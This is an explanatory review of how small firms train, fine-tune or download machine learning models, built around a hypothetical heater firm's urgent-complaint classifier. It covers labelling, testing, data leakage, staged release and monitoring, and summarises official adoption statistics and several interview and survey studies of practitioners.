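# Safety practices in small firms that build their own machine learning models

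## What small firms build and how a model gets made

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many companies rent one as a finished service, for instance a chat assistant or a forecasting feature inside their accounting software. Others use an in-house model, which they train, adapt or host themselves. These firms take on work that a vendor would otherwise do: checking the examples, measuring how often the model errs, and noticing when it gets worse. Small firms, those with fewer than 250 staff, often do this work without a specialist.

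A firm can build its own model in three ways. The first is to train one from scratch on its own records, such as a table of past orders, a folder of photographs of faulty parts or an archive of emails. These models are usually small, and many will train on an ordinary laptop. They learn only from the firm's records, including the mistakes in them.

Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained, usually on a very large dataset, and published for reuse. The firm continues the training on a smaller set of its own examples, perhaps a few thousand. This takes far less data than training from scratch, but the firm inherits whatever was in the original dataset and usually cannot inspect it.

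The third route is to download a pre-trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and deploy it unchanged. The firm needs no training data, but it still needs labelled examples to test the model, because the publisher's results on its own data are weak evidence of how the model will perform on the firm's data.

A hypothetical firm of 30 people sells and repairs electric heaters and receives 10,000 customer messages a month. About 2% of them, or 200, are urgent safety complaints, such as a scorched plug, a smell of burning or an electric shock. The rest concern deliveries, refunds and spare parts. The firm wants a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to move those 200 messages to the top of the queue. Any of the three routes could work. The firm could train a simple word-based model on its archive, fine-tune an open language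 model on old messages, or download a model that already sorts complaints by urgency.

### From raw data to a model in use

Whichever route the heater firm takes, it needs data. Suppose it exports two years of email. The messages contain names, home addresses and occasionally medical details, such as a customer's mother being on oxygen. If nobody removes these details, copies end up on several laptops, and a language model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training text. If older customers mostly telephone, the emails will also contain few examples of how they describe a fault, and the model may serve them worse when they do write.

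Next, somebody has to label the examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, here "urgent" or "not urgent". Many messages are clear, but two colleagues may well disagree about "the plug gets rather warm". If one person labels everything in a hurry with no written rule, the model will copy that person's guesses. Wrong labels also distort testing, because a model that misses a dangerous complaint is counted as correct if the complaint's label is "not urgent".

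The usual check is to have two people label the same messages independently and measure how often they agree, called inter-annotator agreement. The raw figure needs correcting for chance, because two people who each marked a random 2% of messages as urgent would agree on about 96% of them.

During training, software adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Only 2% of messages are urgent, so a model that always answers "not urgent" is right 98% of the time, and training that rewards overall accuracy can produce a model that does almost the same. The firm can give the rare cases more weight, or lower the score at which a message counts as urgent. If it does neither and keeps the software's default settings, complaints about dangerous problems may stay at the bottom of the queue.

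A model set to flag messages too readily burdens staff with false alarms. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 messages a month, 200 of them urgent complaints. If the model finds 80% of the urgent complaints and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, it raises 160 real alarms and 490 false ones. About three in four flagged messages are false alarms, and staff soon start to skim them.

Fine-tuning or deploying a downloaded model creates a security risk, because files in some model formats can run hidden code when opened. A firm that doesn't check where a file came from puts its own computers and its customers' records at risk.

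Testing means running the model on a test set of labelled examples that the firm kept out of training. The heater firm cares most about recall, the share of urgent complaints that the model finds. If the firm sets aside 500 random messages, about ten will be urgent. A model that finds nine of the ten has a measured recall of 90%, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Narrowing that range to roughly 85% to 93% takes around 200 urgent complaints, which means labelling a full month of messages. At 15 seconds per message, that would take one person about 42 hours.

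Testing on the urgent complaints that staff already know about probably makes the test too easy, because those are the ones that people noticed.

A test can also mislead because of data leakage, where training includes information that would not be available in real use. Suppose staff tag a complaint "engineer sent" after they have dealt with it. If the tag stays in the data, the model learns to rely on it and does very well in the test, but new messages don't have the tag yet. This causes harm if the firm trusts the result and stops reading the rest of the queue promptly.

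A firm can release a model all at once or in steps. In a staged release, the firm checks the model at each step and can return to the previous one. The heater firm might let the model mark messages for a month while staff keep reading everything in order of arrival, then let it reorder the queue for one product line, then for all of them. A firm that releases the model all at once may learn of a fault from a customer whose heater has caught fire. If it has already dropped the old routine, staff have nothing to fall back on while someone repairs the model.

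After release, the firm monitors the model by checking its inputs, outputs and errors. If the firm starts selling gas heaters, for example, messages reporting danger may mention headaches and yellow flames. Both are possible signs of carbon monoxide, and the training data contained nothing like them. A change like this is called drift if it makes the model less accurate.

Misses are hard to notice because a message wrongly marked "not urgent" sits among the refund requests. At 80% recall, the firm misses 40 urgent complaints a month among some 9,350 unflagged messages, or about one in 234. A spot check of 100 unflagged messages would find none of them about two times in three. The firm can more easily log every complaint that later turns out to have been urgent and investigate any sudden change in how many messages the model flags, but neither method catches every miss.

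### How many small firms build their own

By official counts, most small firms do not use AI in their business. The OECD (2026) puts use in 2025 at 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% of all American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Use is rising quickly. Among British firms with at least ten staff, it went from 12% in 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to Office for National Statistics figures reported in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

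It is hard to establish how many small firms build their own models. The best recent British figures come from an early 2025 telephone survey of 3,500 firms with five or more staff, carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 24% of the firms that used machine learning had developed it in-house, either fully or by adapting existing software. Another 55% had bought it ready-made and 14% had paid an outside developer. Among firms using tools that process or generate text, 14% had developed them in-house and 71% had bought them.

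The 24% figure is based on 169 firms, so it could easily be six points too high or too low, and DSIT does not break it down by firm size. Since 16% of firms used AI and 21% of those used machine learning, the 24% amounts to a little under 1% of all firms in the survey's scope.

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) used a narrower question, and 6% of AI-using businesses that handle digital data said they used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision systems. This included 13% of large businesses and 2% of sole traders. Across all UK businesses, the share was about 2%. The statisticians warn that some respondents may have counted only formal model training, which would make the figure too low.

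The latest EU-wide breakdown of how firms obtain AI systems covers 2021 and appears in *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Of the firms using AI, 53% had bought ready-to-use systems and 22% had used open-source systems that their own employees modified. Firms could give more than one answer. A quarter of small firms using AI had modified commercial systems with their own staff. Only 6% of small firms used AI that year, so those modifying commercial systems made up about 1.5% of small firms, or somewhat under 20,000 companies across the EU.

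That was before chat assistants became common. Firms that have adopted AI since then have probably mostly bought their tools, so the share of AI users that build their own may well have fallen, even if the number of builders has grown. Spain's statistics office, INE, also publishes the share of firms whose own employees developed their AI, evidently counting only firms that use AI. The table shows INE's figures beside the other official breakdowns by size.

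| Share of firms | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own employees developed the AI, Spain (INE) | 21.8% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| Own employees modified commercial AI, EU AI users, 2021 (Eurostat) | 25% | not given | 39% |
| Use AI to analyse data or build models, UK firms with digital data, 2025–26 (UK government) | 13% | 15% | 32% |
| Have a formal written AI policy, UK AI users, 2025–26 (UK government) | 17% | 22% | 56% |

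Large and small firms differ less in whether they build the AI they use than in whether they use AI at all. According to OECD figures, large firms are about three times as likely as small ones to use AI. Among Spanish firms that use it, large ones are only about one and a half times as likely as small ones to have developed it with their own employees, and medium-sized firms do so about as often as large ones.

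No comparable American number exists. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) covers the changes a business made to use AI, such as training staff, hiring, or bringing in vendors, but not whether the business built or bought its system.

All these counts probably miss some in-house models. A firm that downloads an open model and runs it unchanged has neither developed nor bought anything, so none of DSIT's three answers really fits. DSIT also interviewed whoever was responsible for technology, and acknowledges that this leaves out AI that staff use without telling anyone, which would include a classifier that one employee runs from a laptop.

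*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms that trade on digital platforms in 12 countries, more than two-thirds of them Japanese. Of those using AI, 75% used off-the-shelf tools and 5% used customised AI. The most common use of the customised systems was predicting customer demand (39%), followed by automating processes (34%). The sample is not representative and leans towards retail, and "customised" can include systems made by outside developers. Still, the survey suggests that sales forecasts are a more typical small-firm model than safety classifiers.

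### What can go wrong, and whether size matters

Safety concerns harm to the firm's staff or to people outside it, whereas a bad sales forecast mostly costs the firm its own money. The harm can come from a wrong decision, such as leaving a complaint about a scorched plug in the queue for a week, or from unfair treatment, as when customers who write in a second language wait longer because the model misclassifies their messages. An in-house model also creates privacy and security risks, because it brings new copies of customer data and new software into the firm. False claims about performance can cause harm too. If the heater firm tells a retailer that its system catches 95% of dangerous complaints, and the figure came from a leaky test, the retailer may drop a check of its own.

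Bianchini and colleagues found that 46% of the firms they surveyed had no digital security measures or only minimal ones, and just 13% regularly reviewed which staff could access their information systems. These figures describe small firms in general, and firms that build models may be more careful.

Being small probably makes the other harms worse too. In a 30-person company, the same employee may collect the data, label it, train the model and test it, with no one else in a position to check whether the test was fair. Small firms also have fewer examples of rare cases to test on. Expertise is scarce as well. Statistics Sweden's *Artificial intelligence in enterprises 2025* (2025) reports that 74.7% of the Swedish firms that considered AI and decided against it cited a lack of relevant expertise. DSIT's interviewers found that micro and small businesses commonly used trial and error when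 deciding whether to adopt AI, and one micro business called its own approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Formal calculations of return were more common in larger businesses.

These figures don't test this hypothesis. They describe policies, skills and purchasing decisions, and a firm with a written AI policy can still have a very poor test set. In DSIT's survey, 67% of AI-using firms reported significant human checking of AI output. Such checking is easy enough for a drafted letter but much harder for a classifier that decides what people read first.

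There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. In a small firm, the person who built the model may sit next to the person who answers complaints, and hear about an error the same day. Sector may matter more than size. In the Eurostat figures, 55% of AI-using firms in information and communication had developed their own systems, and a ten-person software company may know more about testing than a hotel chain with thousands of staff. The most useful evidence would compare firms of different sizes on the same practice. If large companies and university researchers let test data leak into training and skip label checks about as often as small firms do, size is not the cause, and small firms need much the same remedies as everyone else, in a form they can afford.

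## What interviews with small teams show

Interviews are better than surveys at explaining why firms skip a check. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people who used machine learning at work, or directed its use, outside the largest technology companies and universities. Twelve of them represented startups. Six of those startups were in the lowest of four resource bands, which generally meant fewer than 15 staff. The other five interviewees came from a small property company, two publicly listed firms with about 100 engineers each, a city's analytics office and a venture capital fund.

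The conversations lasted about an hour each. Hopkins and Booth took notes instead of recording, then broke the notes into 945 coded statements. They sorted those into 101 narrow themes and ended with six broad ones: unrealistic expectations, bias, opaque models, communication, the constant need to revise a model, and privacy law.

The 17 interviews can reveal why small firms work as they do. If an engineer explains that her startup can't afford to train a model twice, cost is an obstacle for at least one firm and probably for others like it. But interviews can't establish how common a practice is. Only one interviewee described training a model several times and keeping the best version. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. This sample was not random, since Hopkins and Booth wrote to strangers and to people in their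 own networks, then followed up further contacts. Interviewees may also describe their practices as more careful than they are.

Everyone in the study used at least linear regression, which fits a simple formula to past data, and many used far more complex methods. Yet people at these organisations often told the researchers "we don't do ML", even where the company advertised machine learning on its website, and several companies turned down an interview for that reason. If a manager gives the same answer to a government survey, the official count of firms that build their own models leaves that firm out. A firm that doesn't think it has a model is also unlikely to test or monitor one.

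### Testing on a small budget

Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two models with different defects, so large technology companies commonly train several versions and release the best. In Hopkins and Booth's sample, only the most technology-focused firm, one of the two listed companies, did this. The engineering director of a pet-care startup, among the smallest firms in the study, said the company could not afford to.

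That startup's data consisted mostly of videos of dogs. Each time it collected more videos, it retrained its model on everything it had, and performance sometimes dropped without warning. The team considered building a separate model for each breed, so that adding a new breed could not damage the results for the others. But it would have had to test many models instead of one, and it expected them to do worse on mixed breeds. The team added new kinds of data only when users' needs required it. This was a reasonable way to keep a trial product stable, but Hopkins and Booth point out that in a released product the same caution leaves known gaps unfixed for longer.

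A firm in this position can at least keep the old model until the new one has done better on the same test set. This requires storing old versions, which only four organisations in the study did thoroughly. The pet-care startup was one of them, thanks to free credits from Google's cloud service. The technology chief of a language-learning startup thought his company was "too early" to store old versions.

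No two companies evaluated their models in the same way, but ten of the 17 interviewees described manual checks on test cases that staff had picked. An executive at a shopping startup called this first step "weak but useful". After his company tuned its recommendations to attract more clicks, the model began to recommend blurry pictures and "weird" content. Although the model was meeting that goal, the team responded by checking examples more strictly. Checking examples works well for faults that show up everywhere but badly for occasional misses. A model that misses one urgent complaint in five will still get five hand-picked ones right about a third of the time.

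Many teams also relied on user feedback, which costs less than in-house testing and shows which errors bother people. However, users then encounter errors before the team does.

Nearly every organisation worried about bias, and the usual remedy was to gather "diverse data". Seven interviewees described doing this, for example by drawing on more sources or recruiting more varied users, but they had no systematic method. The pet-care team could not say which differences between dogs mattered. Both that team and a fitness company discovered that their image backgrounds had to vary too. None of the interviewees had an effective way to test whether a model treated groups fairly, though three said they wanted one. Teams often use accuracy figures to reassure investors, which gives them a reason to delay adding difficult cases that might lower those figures.

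Some interviewees questioned whether they should build a model at all. After a long period of preliminary work, a property startup decided to keep having people value homes, because each property is too unusual and past sales are too sparse. It was happy to automate quality checks, where errors matter less.

### How early data faults spread

A healthcare startup in Hopkins and Booth's study felt safe from blind spots because its training and test images came from the same imaging devices. The test results are a fair estimate of how well the model works on those devices, but they don't measure how well it would work at a clinic with different or dirty equipment.

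For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Google researchers Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 developers and founders in India, the United States and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. Twenty-eight of them worked at startups, and all worked on applications where errors can hurt people, such as cancer detection, lending and landslide warnings. In one case, developers had trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images.

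Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a fault in the data that causes growing damage at later steps. It typically starts when a team collects or labels data, and it stays hidden during testing because the test set has the same fault. It appears once the model is in use, sometimes after two or three years. By then the team may have to collect the data again or abandon the project, and people may already have been harmed. The table lists the four starting points the researchers identified.

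| Where the fault began | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differed from the training data | 54.7% | A traffic camera moved slightly and the model failed to detect violations |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Data on poaching left out most attacks, so patrollers disputed the predicted locations |
| People collecting the data had other priorities | 32.1% | Field partners forgot to reset an app, which logged positions hourly instead of every five minutes |
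| Nobody documented the data properly | 20.8% | Partners changed the data's structure, and a robotics team lost four months of work |

Overall, 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, a figure the researchers call a prevalence, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The researchers identified cascades by reading each transcript and marking the problems the person described, after an interview largely about data problems. They also defined a cascade broadly, to cover everything from wasted time to injury. The figures therefore don't show how often projects go wrong and are better read as a guide to where faults begin.

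Wrong labels can also start a cascade. An interviewee who worked with insurance claims in India estimated that 10% to 15% of the past decisions used as labels were wrong, and said this introduced errors into the models.

The remedies in this study that needed few resources were mostly keeping notes and explaining the purpose of the work. An American team studying marine life recorded even the time of its lunch break, and that note later saved a large part of a dataset. A healthcare team in India gave its data collectors feedback on the quality of their entries as they worked, and quality rose. Hopkins and Booth found little such record-keeping in their sample. Staff knew a great deal about the quirks of their data but shared it in conversation, and only the city's analytics office made a point of writing it down.

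None of the interviewees in that sample had considered whether a customer's request for deletion should also affect a model already trained on that customer's records. Eight said that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and similar laws had not substantially changed their work. The technology-focused listed company, however, had spent over six months of engineering time on compliance and found that this improved its data handling generally.

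### Relying on the user to catch errors

Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees accepted that their models might be biased or wrong, but thought them safe because a person could override the model or stop using it. Two of the five also thought that users needed no special tools to do so. One of these two, the healthcare startup's chief operating officer, called the blind spots "low risk" because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though Hopkins and Booth note that the patient might disagree.

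Hopkins and Booth call this reliance on the user troubling. They cite two studies, from 2003 and 2020, which found that people tend to defer to a model's prediction even when they would do better alone. This is fairly thin support. How much people defer probably depends on the task, time pressure and how often they have seen the model fail. Hopkins and Booth also interviewed the people who built or managed the models, not the users expected to catch the errors, and they describe no firm that had measured how often its users overruled a wrong prediction.

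Still, modest deference to a model is enough to cause harm. Suppose the heater firm's staff read every message themselves and catch 190 of the 200 urgent complaints each month. The firm then adds a model with 80% recall, and staff see its marks as they read. They act on all 160 urgent complaints it flags. If they also accept its wrong "not urgent" mark on half of the other 40, they miss 20, twice as many as without the model. To do as well as before, they would have to overrule it on 30 of those 40. If they stop reading unflagged messages, they miss all 40.

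Three firms had people review the predictions about which the model was least confident. This catches some errors, but many models are overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence is higher than their accuracy, so reviewers never see the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. The healthcare startup's scores were even harder to interpret, because 100% did not mean certainty, nor 50% an even chance. The firm explained this to clinicians when they started using the product, but Hopkins and Booth doubt that such training is enough. They see more promise in the work of a listed pet-diagnostics company, which was working with designers to present its results less definitively, though they admit that nobody has yet solved the problem of communicating uncertainty.

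Newer systems rely on people too. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams about agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The teams worked at organisations ranging from startups to global companies. The researchers also surveyed people working on 86 systems in use or on trial. Even agents that served outside customers typically supported an expert who checked their output. In the survey, 74% of systems depended mainly on human evaluation. Pan and colleagues offer their results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common these practices are. They also found that teams often released an agent to their own employees first, where errors did less harm and colleagues could watch it. A small firm can do the same at almost no cost.

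User checks are more useful when a firm counts the corrections. A Finnish medical transcription company measured how many characters and words people changed in its model's transcripts, and treated a rise as a sign that the model was getting worse. *Practices and Infrastructures for Machine Learning Systems* (Muiruri, Lwakatare and colleagues, 2022) reports this example from interviews with 23 people at 16 organisations in Finland in spring 2021. Five of the organisations were small or medium-sized, defined as having revenue below €50 million.

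Most of the monitoring that Muiruri and colleagues found was of computing infrastructure, such as memory use and response times. These measures can stay normal while the model makes more and more mistakes. The transcription company faced an obvious case of drift when doctors began to say "COVID-19", a word absent from its historical text. Privacy law made drift harder for some organisations to detect, because they could not keep the inputs they needed for comparison. Few tested the whole process from raw data to finished model, though three ran small samples of data through it.

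In the Finnish interviews, Muiruri and colleagues also observed that smaller, younger organisations adopted good engineering practices more easily than older ones with large, scattered teams. They attributed this to the older organisations' legacy systems. But they chose only organisations with a model already in use, and ten of the 23 interviewees held doctorates, so the finding may not apply to a 30-person heater company with no specialist.

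### What has changed since 2021

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that more people who build AI now know it can cause harm, and more of them follow a set procedure for checking. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never considered fairness or transparency part of their work. Since 2023, more have described routine fairness tests, standard documentation and specialist roles. The evidence is mostly self-reported, as 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also found that many practitioners still lack the training and organisational support to do the work well. A very small firm can hardly hire an AI ethics specialist, though it can adopt a documentation template.

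In 2021 two language-learning startups told Hopkins and Booth that they could not afford Google Translate, so they built their own models and narrowed their products to reduce the risk. Many teams in that position would now rent a large language model. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used proprietary models, and teams considered the running costs negligible compared with the cost of expert staff. The other three used open models because of high volumes or rules about sensitive data. A small firm might host its own model for the same reasons.

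A team that rents a model doesn't have to train it, but often has no labelled examples to test it on. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who were building products on language models. Six of them worked at organisations with 50 staff or fewer. Few of the 19 trained models, so most of their systems fall outside the definition of an in-house model. But a firm that hosts an open language model faces the same difficulties.

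Twelve of the 19 interviewees began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and judges whether the answers feel right. One, who was building a creative writing assistant at an organisation with fewer than five people, ran the same prompt for different characters, recorded the results in a large spreadsheet and scored each out of ten. A founder or engineer could do this in an afternoon. Thirteen interviewees also used automated testing, but they found general benchmarks of little use for their products.

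van der Maden and colleagues argue that these informal judgements are a necessary adaptation to language models and not a failure of method. Users can legitimately disagree about whether a story is engaging, and the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. For open-ended writing the argument is convincing. It is much weaker for sorting messages, where a complaint about a scorched plug is urgent whichever model reads it. A firm that uses a language model as a classifier can still label a test set and measure recall, and the content moderation team in the study did calculate a standard accuracy score.

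The most common difficulty came after testing, when 17 of the 19 had results they didn't know how to act on. A low score could come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the documents it searched, and changing one could cause problems with another. A tester told one very small team that its training chatbot sounded patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell from her comment which part of the system to change. The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, and deciding in advance how to detect each likely failure and what to adjust when it happens.

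The study did not systematically compare organisations by size, but a five-person startup and a large enterprise described similar struggles. An interviewee at one organisation with more than 500 staff had asked whether the company would withdraw its product if its answers scored badly for matching their source documents, and nobody answered.

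## What surveys of practitioners show

Since 2022, several groups have surveyed practitioners about how they build and run machine learning systems. Most of the questions were about monitoring, few were about testing, and almost none were about labelling. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through their own contacts, social media or paid panels, so the percentages describe the respondents, not firms in general.

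### How many models go unmonitored

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, asked practitioners to estimate what percentage of deployed projects had monitored models. The researchers sent the questionnaire to partner companies and posted it on social media between January and April 2022. They received 188 complete responses from 25 countries, and Brazil had the most respondents. Of the respondents, 45% worked at companies with at least 2,000 staff. The other 55% worked at smaller companies, some of which may have had well over 250 staff, the limit for a small firm.

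Zimelewicz and colleagues asked people what share of projects had monitoring. Of the 160 who answered, 33% said less than 20%, 21% said between 20% and 40%, and only 19% said more than 80%. The paper gives no overall average. Taking the midpoint of each band gives about 42%, and the average must be between 32% and 52% wherever the answers fell within the bands.

The paper gives an interval of 32.8% to 33.3% around the 33% figure, which is much too narrow for 160 people. The usual calculation gives about 26% to 40%. The researchers used bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the answers many times to see how much the result varies. They drew 1,000 samples, and the printed interval has the width one would expect for the average of those 1,000 results. That width shrinks as the computer draws more samples, even if no more people are surveyed.

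Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, asked 91 practitioners in 11 countries whether they monitored their systems in use, and 77% said they did. The researchers recruited 63 of the respondents through adverts on LinkedIn and X and direct messages on LinkedIn, and the other 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than a third of the sample lived in Pakistan.

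The 77% and the 42% do not contradict each other, because the surveys used different questions. Someone who monitors one of five systems could truthfully answer yes to Naveed and colleagues but would report a share of 20% to Zimelewicz and colleagues. The two questions are equivalent for a firm with a single model, but neither paper reports results for such firms separately.

*The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, is based on an annual survey that 135 practitioners answered between 31 August and 1 December 2025. While the survey was still open, the institute announced in its newsletter that about 40% of organisations had no monitoring for their machine learning, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. The final report does not repeat the figure, and readers cannot check it there because the chart on monitoring lists only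 tools, with no answer for "none".

In the final report, 42% of respondents chose monitoring as a challenge, more than chose any other option. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety also published this result as 16%. The two figures are consistent if 16% is the share of all selections and 42% is the share of respondents. Neither figure measures how many teams do monitoring, since a team can find it hard and still do it.

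DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs courses for people who work with data, asked respondents in 2025–2026 whether they used tools to monitor models in use. According to its *Machine Learning & MLOps*, 30% did not monitor models at all. The page does not give the number of respondents, but the published percentages fit 27 answers, so the 30% would be eight people. With so few answers, the true share among similar people could be from about 16% to 49%. Some of the eight may have had nothing to monitor, since 17% of respondents in the same survey had no model in use.

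It's not clear whether monitoring is becoming more common. In the institute's interim figures, the share without monitoring rose from about 30% to 40% in a year. In DataTalks.Club's figures, it fell from 58% to 30% between two waves about a year apart. A change in who answered could account for much of that fall. The earlier wave included more people with no model in use, and DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* for that wave shows that 37% of its respondents came from North America, compared with 14% in the later one.

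### What people monitor and what gets in the way

Practitioners who monitor their models differ in what they track and how. In the 2022 survey, 63% of the 153 people who answered said they monitored a model's inputs and outputs, 62% monitored its outputs and the decisions that followed from them, and only 13% monitored fairness. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents used automated monitoring, 19% checked by hand and 9% relied on user feedback. Experienced practitioners were no more likely than beginners to automate monitoring.

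Three-quarters of the people who monitored had run into a problem with a system in use, compared with a little under half of those who did not. Only about 20 people did not monitor, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who don't monitor may miss problems, or people may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

About 40% of respondents needed three days or more to notice a problem and fix it. The heater firm receives roughly 20 urgent complaints in three days, and a faulty model could put any of them in the wrong place in the queue.

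Naveed and colleagues also asked respondents who did monitoring what made it difficult, and 31 replied. Their most common complaint was the extra work, such as learning new tools and dealing with false alarms. The second was setting the tools up, including choosing the threshold for an alert. One respondent wanted simple ready-made tools for small systems and could not find any. People who did not do monitoring were not asked this question, so the answers may leave out whatever stopped them. In the 2022 survey, people most often mentioned having to build their own monitoring tools, choosing what to measure and having no experience of monitoring.

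How much work monitoring takes also depends on what the model does. Demand forecasting was the most common use in the institute's survey, chosen by 52% of respondents. A shop that forecasts its sales learns the real figure at the end of the month and can compare it with the forecast in a spreadsheet. The heater firm gets no count of the complaints its model missed, so it has to look for them.

In DataTalks.Club's survey, 48% did not retrain models already in use. In the 2022 survey, 71% of respondents said their organisations did not follow MLOps, a set of routines for releasing, monitoring and retraining models. Leaving a model unchanged can be reasonable if someone checks that it still works, but a firm that doesn't monitor its model cannot tell whether it needs retraining.

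### Labelling and testing

The 2022 survey contains no figures on how people label or test. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, a fuller account of the same 188 answers, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) explain that they kept the survey focused by asking about practices only in understanding the problem, deployment and monitoring. They left out data collection, data preparation (which included labelling), training and evaluation, but respondents rated data collection, data preparation and evaluation among the most relevant phases of a project. The survey also included an open question about problems in every phase, but the answers describe difficulties rather than practices.

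The institute's survey covers one kind of test, which takes place as a new model goes into use. Forty-nine per cent of respondents reported A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Thirty-one per cent reported canary releases, which give the new version to a small share of users first, and 27% reported progressive rollouts, which extend it step by step. Both are forms of staged release, and respondents could select both, so the share using at least one lies between 31% and 58%. Eighty-four per cent had an automated system for releasing software, which suggests a technically well-equipped group. A 30-person firm with no specialist probably does less of this testing.

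### Developers who reuse pre-trained models

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is the only survey here with figures on both data quality and testing. It combines interviews with developers who build software on pre-trained models, a survey of a larger group, and a comparison of the results with 874 reported incidents. These developers are in a similar position to a small firm that fine-tunes or downloads a model.

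For the interviews, the researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users, starting with paying subscribers and then working down from the largest organisations. Seventeen agreed to a time and 13 turned up. The researchers also interviewed five of their own contacts, and they set aside two interviews that produced nothing useful. Of the remaining 16 people, seven worked at large organisations, three at medium-sized ones and five at small ones, and one was an open-source developer.

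Fourteen of the 16 described some form of testing, but its quality varied widely. One developer picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others combined automatic scores with human review. Ten had built or adapted a set of test examples. One interviewee, who worked on customer support at a small organisation, tested for made-up answers using transcripts of real support conversations. Only seven monitored the model's inputs and outputs after release.

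Nine interviewees worked on the quality of their data. One, at a small organisation whose speech recognition served children in rural areas, collected recordings of more accents with the help of local groups and fine-tuned the model on them. Interviewees mentioned labelling mainly as a source of disagreement. A developer at a large organisation said that one person may consider an answer correct and another wrong, and that settling this can take months.

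Few interviewees researched a model before choosing it. Five read about its known weaknesses, and three examined the data behind it. One developer checked the code that loads a model for anything malicious and preferred a file format that cannot run code when opened. Eight relied on the reputation of the company that published the model or dataset. One of the eight said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

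Gao and colleagues conclude that developers know about the risks but do too little at the start of a project. An interviewee's failure to mention a practice is weak evidence for this, because people do not list everything they do. The survey could have tested the conclusion, but to keep the questionnaire short, the researchers asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Early checks on a model and monitoring of inputs and outputs were each mentioned by fewer than half, so the survey has no figures for either.

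The researchers recruited 130 information technology workers on Prolific and kept 86 after removing those who lacked experience, described their projects unconvincingly or failed an attention check. About half of the respondents had built between one and five pieces of software on pre-trained models. Respondents rated how often they followed each practice on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task).

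More than 80% of respondents said ensuring data quality was a regular task or a priority, and around 75% said the same about building a set of test examples. Testing for bad model behaviour scored 3.22, compared with 2.95 for data problems and 2.94 for misuse. The first score is about a quarter of a point higher than the other two, a small but statistically significant difference. Collecting users' feedback costs little, but it had the lowest score of any practice, at 2.86, and 13% of respondents never did it.

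Between 78% and 97% of respondents rated each risk as very or extremely important, and at least 74% agreed with every suggested difficulty except the trade-off between safety and performance. Staff shortages and poor model documentation scored highest, at 4.26 out of 5, but lack of money and time still scored 4.00. People tend to agree with survey statements, and these answers are so uniform that the exact ranking means little.

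The third part of the study uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI systems. Gao and colleagues downloaded all 874 incidents on 13 January 2025. Two of the researchers then sorted the incidents by the risks that the interviewees had described, allowing more than one risk per incident. In trial rounds, their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

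Of the incidents, 50.3% involved an unreliable model, for example a self-driving car that ran a red light. Harmful or biased output appeared in 32.4%, careless use or use outside the intended purpose in 30.9%, and deliberate misuse in 27.7%. One company's automated system dismissed employees with no human involved. Problems with fine-tuning data accounted for only 7.6%, although 97% of the survey respondents had called the content of this data very or extremely important.

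Developers may be right about the importance of data. People who report an incident see what the system did but can rarely see the data behind it, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If poor labels make a firm's model miss complaints, the report will describe an unreliable model.

The researchers put more emphasis on careless or unintended use, which had the lowest importance score in the survey (4.21 out of 5) but appeared in nearly a third of incidents. They infer that developers give it too little attention. The survey only weakly supports this, since 81% of respondents still rated the risk as very or extremely important and the highest score for any risk was only 4.56. The interviews support it a little better, because only six of the 16 people raised the subject. The incidents more often involved systems whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage (20%, compared with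 9% of the systems that survey respondents described). Incident databases also depend on what people choose to report.

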